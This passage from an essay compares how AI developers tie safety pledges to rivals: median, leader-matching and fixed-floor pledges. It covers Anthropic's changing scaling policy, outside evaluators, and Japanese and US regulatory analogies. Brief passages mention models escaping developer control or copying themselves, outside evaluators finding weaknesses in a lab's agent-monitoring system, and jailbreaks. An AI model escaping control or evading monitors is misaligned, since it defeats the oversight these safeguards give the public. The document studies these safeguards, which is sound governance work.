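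Nobody can estimate the chance of a severe AI accident precisely enough to tell those two cases apart. A court would therefore struggle to apply the formula and might rely more on custom, because it can at least find out what other companies do. This helps a company that follows common practice. But courts would then rely on custom most where the risks are least understood, which is also where they would find it hardest to notice that the whole industry had lagged.

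The defence works better for a firm that has raised its safeguards to the median than for one that, like E, has lowered them to it and can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Courts also act only after the harm. The tugs' owner could pay for lost cargo, but an AI company that follows an industry custom too weak to prevent severe harm may cause damage that no payment can repair.

### When the middle is too low

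Hand's objection applies to any median pledge. A median only shows how firms compare with each other, so a firm can be at the median of a group in which nearly every firm is dangerous. Suppose the latest models need safeguards at level 7 to keep the risk acceptable. Only E is above that level, yet all five firms can keep a median pledge once A and B have raised their safeguards to 5.

The pledge also does little to bring the group up to 7 later. The levels are now 5, 5, 5, 6 and 9, so every firm complies, and the median stays at 5 however capable the models become. If one of the firms at 5 voluntarily moved up to 6, the median would rise to 6 and the other two would have to follow. That would be a benefit of the design, but no firm has promised to take the first step.

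Under a two-sided rule, the most careful firms may drop to the median, E from 9 to 5 and D from 6 to 5. If every firm moves to the median, the average safety level drops from 5.2 to 5, even though A and B have improved. Under a one-sided rule, D and E stay where they are, and the average rises to 6. These averages are only rough guides, but a median pledge that lets firms fall can leave the industry less careful overall.

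### Which firms count

The median can also fall without any firm changing its safeguards. If two companies with weak protections, both at level 1, join the original five, the levels become 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the median drops from 5 to 4. B no longer has to improve, and A has to rise by 2 levels instead of 3. Under a two-sided rule, C, D and E may all come down to 4. The table shows how much the choice of group matters for C, which stays at level 5 throughout.

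| Firms in the group | Levels in order | Median | What a two-sided pledge means for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5 | no change |
| A to E and two entrants | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 4 | may fall by 1 |
| A to D and two entrants | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | may fall by 2 |
| B to E | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5.5 | must rise by 0.5 |

A firm therefore has a reason to count every weak newcomer as a rival if it wants to save money, and to keep the group of rivals small if it wants to put pressure on others. It could defend the larger group as a broad view of the industry.

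Real lists have the same problem. METR's list has twelve developers and the list from Williams and colleagues has thirteen, and the extra firm could change the median. Both lists include OpenAI and Anthropic alongside companies such as Cohere, Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which may not have comparable models. Both also omit developers that had not published a framework, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. If those developers are less careful, as they may well be, a median of published frameworks makes the industry look safer than it is.

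A pledge could reduce this problem by naming the group in advance, or by letting an outside body decide who belongs to it. It could also weight the firms by size. Suppose A to E have 50, 50, 100, 300 and 200 million users. Counting up from the least careful firm, the halfway point of 350 million users falls within D, so the weighted median is 6. If the two entrants have 10 million users each, the halfway point moves to 360 million, which is still within D, so they don't change the median. But a firm with more than half of all users would set the standard alone, and the number of users is a poor measure of the danger of a model escaping its developer's control.

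### "State of the art" and "at least as good"

Some official standards compare a company with its industry without using the median. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the most advanced models to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, meaning one at the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond accepted best practice. A safeguard can qualify before most firms, or even any, have adopted it. The standard is therefore closest to matching the most careful firm, and it may be stricter, since that firm could be behind the research.

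The code is more lenient about security. It appears to make an allowance for comparable open models, which Williams and colleagues trace to Commitment 6. This allowance resembles tying a pledge to the least careful rival.

A company can also adopt common practice without promising to match it. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code and secondarily on its own survey of existing company policies. A new developer that copied the sample would adopt much of what established companies already do.

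The transport rule that Williams and colleagues cite, which compares a new system with the existing state of the art, is called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). Because the comparison is overall, a new system can be worse on one hazard if it is sufficiently better on another. If an existing railway has three collisions and two door accidents in a decade, a new one with one collision and three door accidents could pass, assuming the accidents are equally serious, because its total is four instead of five.

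GAMAB resembles a one-sided median if a new system is compared with a typical one in service, and the leader anchor if it is compared with the best one. It differs from both because it compares how dangerous systems are, not how strong their safeguards are. Suppose a developer protects a new model with the same level-5 safeguards as its last one, but the new model is twice as dangerous. A pledge to match the industry's median safeguards would allow the release, but GAMAB would not if the last model were the standard of comparison.

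## The case for matching the most careful firm

Under a pledge to match the most careful firm, one company's improvement raises the standard for all the others. This can make an expensive safeguard worth adopting. In the earlier example of five firms, a firm that adopted a safeguard alone paid 3 units and got back 1. If the other four have pledged to match the leader, it gets back 5 units, 1 from its own safeguard and 1 from each of the four copies, for a net gain of 2. It breaks even if only two rivals have made the pledge and gains if three or more have.

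The pledge also spreads knowledge. The leader pays to find out which safeguards work, and its rivals can skip the failed attempts. The rivals also know that at least one company has used these safeguards and stayed in business, though one company's success is weaker evidence than the success of the majority that already meets a median standard.

No frontier developer appears to have promised to match the most careful firm in every case. Anthropic has come closest, with three commitments that apply in different circumstances.

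### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

The commitments appear in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had an appendix with the same title in February.

| Scenario | Trigger | What Anthropic promises to meet | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its own recommendations for the industry | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
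| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | The overall risk reduction of those competitors, as far as Anthropic can tell | Yes, until it meets that standard |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | The performance of that safeguard, through "a significant effort" | Not necessarily |

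Both promises of delay depend on whether a "highly capable" model has arrived. Anthropic will treat that point as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It will also treat it as reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI has taken over research work, and looks likely to increase further.

That point may be near. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The policy uses a different baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, so METR's figure does not show whether that point has been reached. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

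If Anthropic is in the lead, no rival can set the standard, so the company must meet the recommendations it has written for the whole industry. These are very demanding for a highly capable model. The developer should be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It should make similar arguments about malicious employees and about the model itself. But if Anthropic is six months ahead and this work takes nine months, a rival could catch up before the work is finished. The obligation may then lapse, even if that rival is careless.

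The commitment about well-protected competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant rival has adequate protections. If there are four rivals and Anthropic is 90 per cent sure about each, it can be only about 66 per cent sure about all of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming the judgements are independent. That is hardly strong evidence. One secretive or careless company is enough to keep the commitment from applying. The trigger therefore depends on the least careful rival, even though the standard that follows may be high.

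It is also unclear how high a standard Anthropic's pledge sets. Anthropic promises to meet or exceed the "overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", which ties the pledge to the most careful firm only if it means matching every competitor. If three rivals have safety levels of 7, 8 and 9, matching all of them means reaching 9, but a company could take the phrase to mean their typical level, which is 8.

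Neither promise of delay covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless or secretive. In February Anthropic withdrew its broader pledge to pause, so the only commitment in Appendix A that still applies here is to general upleveling. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too, and the policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Rivals cannot plan around that wording because it describes Anthropic's attitude and doesn't commit it to pausing.

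General upleveling is the closest of the three to a pure leader anchor. It applies to models at any capability level, one better safeguard at one competitor is enough to trigger it, and it can only strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. It also compares safeguards one at a time, so Anthropic could copy one company's misuse filters and another's weight protection without deciding which company is the most careful overall. Williams and Freund welcome the commitment for supporting a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to adopt it.

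A weakness of Anthropic's commitment to match rivals' safety measures is that it excludes measures that would cost Anthropic much more than they cost the rival. Suppose a rival spends $50 million on a better filter. If Anthropic could build an equivalent for the same amount, it must make a significant effort to do so. If an equivalent would cost Anthropic $200 million because its systems work differently, the commitment does not apply, however much risk the filter removes. Even when the commitment applies, Anthropic can keep training and releasing models while it catches up, and the policy sets no deadline.

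### The race to the top

Rivals sometimes copy good practice without any pledge, and Anthropic has long relied on this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways one careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which puts pressure on competitors to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee all developers.

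Amodei's evidence is mainly about recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice. He tells them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and presents this kind of pressure as a powerful way to counteract it.

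The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits, and he doesn't say how many practices rivals adopted or kept. Rivals can also show interest in a practice without paying for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention its safety practices. Competitors could then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

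Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. A company gets credit as soon as it announces a safeguard, but outsiders may take months to learn how well it works. This favours safeguards that sound impressive when announced over dull ones, such as restricting which employees can access the model weights.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Suppose the next generation of models needs safeguards at level 12. If A, B, C and D all rise to match E, every firm is at 9, a great improvement on today but still 3 levels short. A pledge tied to the industry median has the same limitation.

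The objection matters more because Anthropic builds more powerful AI to stay in front. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards more powerful AI, and drawing its competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the safety at the top is inadequate, especially as Amodei admits that a company can raise its rivals' standards to some extent without being first.

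Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are almost enough will find the bargain much better. The disagreement is mostly about how much protection powerful AI needs, and less about how readily firms copy each other.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A recent case shows how upward matching works in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes are safe. Amodei did not rely only on Anthropic's example, and also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

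OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and wrote that OpenAI would adopt them too. The only competitor clause in OpenAI's framework concerns rivals with weaker safeguards, so the framework did not require him to do this.

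Anthropic made an awkward start by naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreeing to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing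 the redacted material. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the scope is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes short pilots that limit which staff the evaluators may talk to. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which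 was a central part of Amodei's proposal.

Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening but thinks it falls well short of employee-level access. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even after Altman had made his promise. By December, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had not fully kept its commitment either, because both companies want to protect trade secrets.

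It is also hard to tell how much of this OpenAI did because of Anthropic. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI that ended a month before Amodei's essay. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and the two found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In late September, OpenAI and other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent assessment. OpenAI's November announcement cites the accord but, as Mowshowitz notes, leaves out Altman's pledge.

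The case gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, since a rival publicly accepted a higher standard within a day. But OpenAI matched the wording of the standard much faster than it matched the access. A pledge to match the most careful firm would therefore need to specify whether it covers that firm's promises or its actions.

### Two public standards set by the best performer

Governments have made the best performance in an industry the standard for everyone else. Two examples show how this can work when an authority chooses and enforces the benchmark.

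#### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan introduced the Top Runner programme in the late 1990s to make cars and appliances use less energy. It works in four steps:

1. Officials divide each type of product into classes by features such as size and function.
2. They find the most efficient model on the market in each class.
3. They set a target at about that level, adjusted for the technical progress they expect, and give manufacturers several years to reach it.
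4. In the target year, each manufacturer's products in the class must meet the target on average, weighted by the number of units it ships.

Suppose the best refrigerator in a class uses 300 units of electricity a year, and officials make that the target. A manufacturer may still sell a model that uses 340, as long as it sells an equal number that use 260. This makes the rule cheaper to obey than a ban on every model above 300.

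The programme makes other allowances for cost. Officials can exclude a model from the benchmark if its efficiency depends on an unusual and very expensive technology, and manufacturers with small sales are exempt from enforcement. The benchmark is also a product that a company already sells, so it has passed some commercial test.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reports in its brochure *Top Runner Program* that room air conditioners became 67.8 per cent more efficient between the 1997 and 2004 financial years, against a forecast of 66.1 per cent. Refrigerators improved by 55.2 per cent between 1998 and 2004, against a forecast of 30.5 per cent. These figures compare efficiency over time and include no manufacturers outside the programme, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Refrigerators may have beaten the forecast because the programme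 worked very well or because the target was too easy.

#### Hazardous pollutants under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1990, has a stricter rule for pollutants such as mercury. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) groups plants by industry and works out a minimum standard for each group. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best 12 per cent, or of the best five plants if the group has fewer than 30.

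Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The cleanest six, or 12 per cent, emit 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 units of a pollutant for the same output. New plants may emit no more than 1 unit. Existing plants may emit no more than 2, the average of the six, and generally have up to three years to comply.

The EPA may not use cost as a reason to relax these minimum standards. It considers cost only when deciding whether to set stricter ones. Power plants are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the agency had to consider cost before deciding whether to regulate them under this part of the law.

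The agency adopted limits for coal- and oil-fired power plants in 2012, and later reported that mercury emissions from coal plants were 86 per cent lower in 2017 than in 2010. The rule contributed to the drop, but so did cheap natural gas, which was driving coal plants out of business in the same years.

The EPA calculates a separate minimum for each pollutant, so the best plant for mercury may not be the best for acid gases. Companies objected that this could produce limits that no real plant had met all at once. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's method in *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016). An AI company that tried to match the best rival on every safeguard would face the same difficulty. For example, the rival with the best monitoring may keep detailed records of what users ask, while the one with the best privacy protection deletes them.

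#### What an AI pledge could borrow

The distinction between new and existing plants would suit AI well. A company could match the leader's safeguards for each new model and have more time to improve safeguards on models already in use, because changing those may disrupt customers.

The averaging rule would work badly because the industry is so small. With thirteen developers, 12 per cent is fewer than two firms. The version for small groups averages the best five, which in the example of A to E means all of them. Their average safety level is 5.2, barely above the median of 5, so a rule meant to match the best performers would set a roughly median standard.

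Both programmes also give companies time to catch up and rely on an authority that can demand data and penalise those who fall short. A voluntary pledge could easily include a deadline, but a group of competitors would find it much harder to create such an authority.

### The leader has nobody to match

A pledge to match the most careful rival can require less of the leader than it already does. Under a two-sided rule, the leader, E, could drop from 9 to D's level of 6 and still keep its pledge.

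If all five firms sign such a pledge, the result depends on who moves first. If A, B, C and D rise to 9 before E changes anything, E has to stay at 9 because its best rival is now there too. If E drops to 6 first, the other firms no longer have to rise above 6, and all five end up there. Removing a safeguard is usually quicker than building one, so the lower result is a real danger.

A one-sided rule prevents this by keeping E at 9, but it gives E no reason to improve. Top Runner deals with the problem differently, by requiring the maker of the best model to bring the average of its other products in that class up to the target too. Anthropic's solution is to hold itself to its own recommendations when it is in the lead. But it defines a lead by capability, so a company with the best safeguards and only the second-best model would not qualify.

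### Holding back improvements

A firm may also hold back if doing better would raise the standard it must meet later. The economist Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analysed this problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its production target earned a bonus that year but got a higher target the next. Managers therefore had a reason to produce less than they could.

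In Weitzman's model, the planner pays a fixed bonus for each unit of output above the target and adds part of any excess to the next target. An extra unit of output therefore earns the bonus once and reduces the factory's bonuses in every later year. If the factory discounts future income, the extra unit is worth:

effective reward = b × r ÷ (r + λ)

Here b is the bonus per unit, r is the yearly discount rate, and λ is the share of the excess that the planner adds to the target. If the discount rate is 10 per cent and the planner adds half the excess, the effective reward is one sixth of the bonus (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If the planner never adjusts the target, the factory keeps the full bonus.

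Something similar could happen to E. Suppose it develops a safeguard that would take it from 9 to 12, and hopes to win customers with it. Once its rivals match it, E loses its advantage but can't return to 9, because its best rival is now at 12. Foreseeing this, E might release the improvement in small steps, or test it privately until it was certain about keeping it. Discouraging experiments would be especially unfortunate here, since the leader is the firm best placed to run them.

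The comparison with Weitzman's factory is not exact. Only firms at or near the top can raise the standard, so C could go from 5 to 7 without affecting its own future obligations. The leader may also welcome a higher standard if meeting it would cost its rivals more. E has already paid to develop its safeguard, so a pledge that forces four competitors to develop their own could well improve its position.

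A delay before rivals must match the leader would reduce the problem. In the example above, future losses cancel five sixths of the bonus. If each increase in the target came five years later, the present value of those losses would fall by 38 per cent, and the effective reward would rise from one sixth to nearly half of the bonus. Five years is far too long for AI, where a model can be out of date within months, but even a short delay would give the leader some benefit from being first. However, the other firms would run weaker safeguards in the meantime.

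### Methods that do not transfer

The most careful firm's safeguards may be too expensive for a rival with a different business. Suppose the most careful firm sells only to 1,000 companies and spends $200 checking each one, or $200,000 in total. The same checks would cost a rival with 300 million users $60 billion. Its shareholders would not accept this, and the money would almost certainly prevent more harm elsewhere.

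Other methods work at one company but not at another. A firm that runs its model on its own computers can filter out dangerous requests and suspend the users who make them. A developer that publishes its model's weights can copy the filters, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them. That developer would have to reduce the danger before release, perhaps by removing hazardous material from the training data.

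These cases are a reason to match the leader's results and let each company choose its own methods. Anthropic's upleveling commitment does this by referring to a competitor's performance standard, and it handles excessive cost by applying only when the cost is comparable. The EPA's limits also generally apply to emissions, so a plant may choose what equipment it uses to meet them. But the EPA can measure the mercury a plant emits. A company that wants to match a rival's success in preventing weapons misuse has no comparable way to measure that success, and may copy the rival's methods because it can observe nothing else.

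## The case for a fixed floor whatever rivals do

A firm with a fixed floor names a minimum level of protection and keeps to it, whether its rivals strengthen, weaken or hide their own protections. Nobody has to decide which companies count as rivals, or monitor them to confirm that one has dropped a safeguard. A manager who wants to cut a protection can't cite a competitor as the reason, because the pledge doesn't mention competitors.

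A fixed floor is also easier for outsiders to verify. To check whether firm C is keeping a median pledge, an auditor needs the safety levels of all five firms. If C has pledged a fixed floor of 5, the auditor needs only C's level. Customers, insurers and governments can plan around that floor because other companies' decisions won't change it.

A fixed floor also limits how far a decline in safeguards spreads. Suppose A, B, D and E all drop to level 1. If the anchors count only C's rivals, every two-sided rival-based pledge now lets C drop to 1 as well, while a fixed floor of 5 keeps it at 5. C's users still have fewer accidents, its model is still less likely to escape, and its staff keep the safeguard in working order, although one protected developer does not make the industry safe and attackers can often switch to another model. Keeping the safeguard in use at even one developer could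 also help lawmakers, because it gives them a working example to copy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's current policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet.

Karnofsky nevertheless opposes most unilateral commitments, largely because of what happened to the one Anthropic made.

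### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered the models current at the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger protections. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the required protections were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

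The policy had a margin for error. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed for models to start failing its warning tests at about one sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous, and it tested after every fourfold increase. Suppose the danger point is 600 units, so the warning point is 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test comes at 396 at the latest, well short of 600. If a model failed and the stronger protections weren't ready, training had to stop.

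Anthropic said in a footnote that it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when judging how dangerous a model was, because a catastrophic risk from their models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The only exception was the "extreme emergency" clause described earlier. This policy was probably as close to a fixed floor as any frontier developer has come.

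Anthropic loosened the policy several times before removing the promise to pause. The change log it published with version 3.0 gives the company's reasons for the earlier changes.

| Effective date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold buffer and doubled the maximum time between tests from three months to six | The science of testing could not support a precise buffer, and frequent tests crowded out better ones |
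| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was more likely to come through a trick that many users could copy |
| 24 February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |

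The October 2024 version also widened the competitor clause, so the floor was already conditional on rivals sixteen months before Anthropic gave up the pause. Anthropic still described the policy in March 2025 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

The most awkward change came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it put the ASL-3 protections into effect and first had to meet the standard. The stated reason may be sound. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard had ever covered sophisticated insiders, and he thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

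Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For a model that could help a well-resourced team create a biological weapon far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that such a team would gain no significant help from using the model or stealing it. Meeting that standard would probably take security at about RAND's level 4.

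The commitments Anthropic makes whatever its rivals do are still a fixed floor, but a lower one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, but that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's official reason was the collective action problem described earlier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

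Karnofsky doubts that one firm's pause would lead others to pause too. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would see it as a chance to overtake. If he is right, a firm that pauses in the hope of starting a general slowdown has misjudged its rivals' incentives.

He also thinks a pause would often fail as a warning. There may be a long period, which he calls a "grey zone", when a company can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had stopped all training in May 2025, it would have spent those months asking governments to act on a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

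Karnofsky's most troubling point is that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's own judgement. People at the company expected the policy's next thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But a floor of this kind takes effect only when a firm reports that its own model has crossed a threshold, and a higher floor gives the firm more to lose by reporting this.

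Karnofsky also believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection against weapons-related "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Preventing jailbreaks takes work from many teams with other priorities. They have to build filters, fit them into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, and make sure that partners who sell the model use the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner does better by chasing a personal best than a world record.

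His account comes from inside the company that avoided a large potential cost, and he had pushed for the change for about a year. His points also support different conclusions. The grey zone and the behaviour of rivals count against any promise to pause alone. The pressure on testing and the success with jailbreaks count only against setting the floor too high, and a fairly demanding floor could still be compatible with them.

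### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky always saw the policy as a first version that Anthropic would revise, and wishes people would judge each revision on its merits. His critics mostly accept that the old version was unworkable, but they object to how Anthropic presented it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collects many of their replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should answer for having published it. He reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and pointed to the bold text of the 2023 policy. He has since explained that he meant only that the policy set clear conditions,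 not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, prefers the new policy but concedes that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who works on AI governance, makes the objection most relevant to a fixed floor. He argues that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when conditions turn unfavourable, since it is easy to keep in good ones. Anthropic explained the change largely by conditions such as fierce competition and little political interest in strict regulation, which were the conditions in which the promise would have made a difference.

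Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later. He still calls it a broken promise, and he sees a problem with asking people to judge revisions only on their merits, because public anger was the only penalty for breaking the old commitments. Karnofsky treats that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. But if nobody minds when a company lowers its floor for a plausible reason, the company can lower it whenever it finds one.

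A reader named I.M.J. McInnis questions whether political conditions were outside Anthropic's control. McInnis argues that if the company wanted governments to slow everyone down, it should have told the public loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei has more recently called for legislation, which partly addresses this criticism.

Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise but use the competitor clause to escape it, which would reward the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could withdraw the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, but worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them too, without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. No fixed floor prevents this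 kind of decline, because firms can rewrite their policies without needing a competitor clause.

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that really hurt the company. Its six-week delay in November 2026 is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, though it may be too short to count. The delay also shows that a firm can slow down without having promised to, but an unpromised delay helps the public less because nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

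### Who can rewrite the floor

The terms of a fixed floor do not let it drop when rivals become less careful, but the firm that set the floor can still replace it with a lower one. The strength of the pledge therefore depends on who must approve a change, how much notice the public gets, and whether the firm has to give its reasons.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version, with a record of what has changed, by the day it takes effect. This is more than many companies promise, but it lets Anthropic change the policy without advance notice. According to Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes, staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and many had seen drafts at least three months before it came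 out. The public got the finished policy on the day it replaced the old one. American regulators, by contrast, normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it.

The Trust also has less power over changes to the policy than over some decisions made under it. It must approve any risk report in which a comparison with rivals plays a major role, but Anthropic only has to consult it before changing the policy. The Trust can appoint members of the board, so its opinion matters, but it can't veto a change. A company that struggles to get approval for an exception could therefore change the policy instead.

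Stronger procedures would be simple to design. A firm could allow itself to raise its floor immediately. To lower it, the firm would have to give 90 days' notice, publish its reasons at the start of that period, and get the consent of a body that its executives do not control. Under this rule, the change of 14 May 2025 could not have taken effect before 12 August. Anthropic would have had to meet the original security standard in May, hold back the model that the standard was meant to protect, or admit that it had fallen short.

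Slow revision also delays changes that correct mistakes. Karnofsky considered version 3.0 urgent and thought the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day. Policies also need frequent repair while the field is young. Anthropic put version 3.1 into effect on 2 April 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. A notice period that applies only to reductions would not delay most of this work, though a firm might then describe a reduction as a clarification. The exclusion of insiders is hard to classify, because some staff believed that the standard had never covered them.

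### The Seoul commitments

A promise that many companies make together might be harder to rewrite. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Others joined later.

Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would stay below them. It also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. As a last resort, the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

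The signatories made the same promise, but each company set its own thresholds, so they had no common floor. A firm can keep the commitments while tolerating risks that another firm would find alarming. The companies could seek advice from governments and other outsiders, but they did not need any authority to approve their thresholds, and no authority could punish a breach.

The promise to publish had an effect, and many of the frameworks compared here date from the months before the Paris summit. But METR's 2025 survey covers only twelve companies, so at least four of the original sixteen are missing. Companies have kept the last-resort promise less well. Most developers have since written only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing, and OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is also hard to reconcile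 with what it signed in Seoul. It could reply that a company that sets its own thresholds may also revise them, but any signatory could excuse itself the same way.

### What the law fixes

A legal floor would remove the power to rewrite from the company. Existing laws do this only in part.

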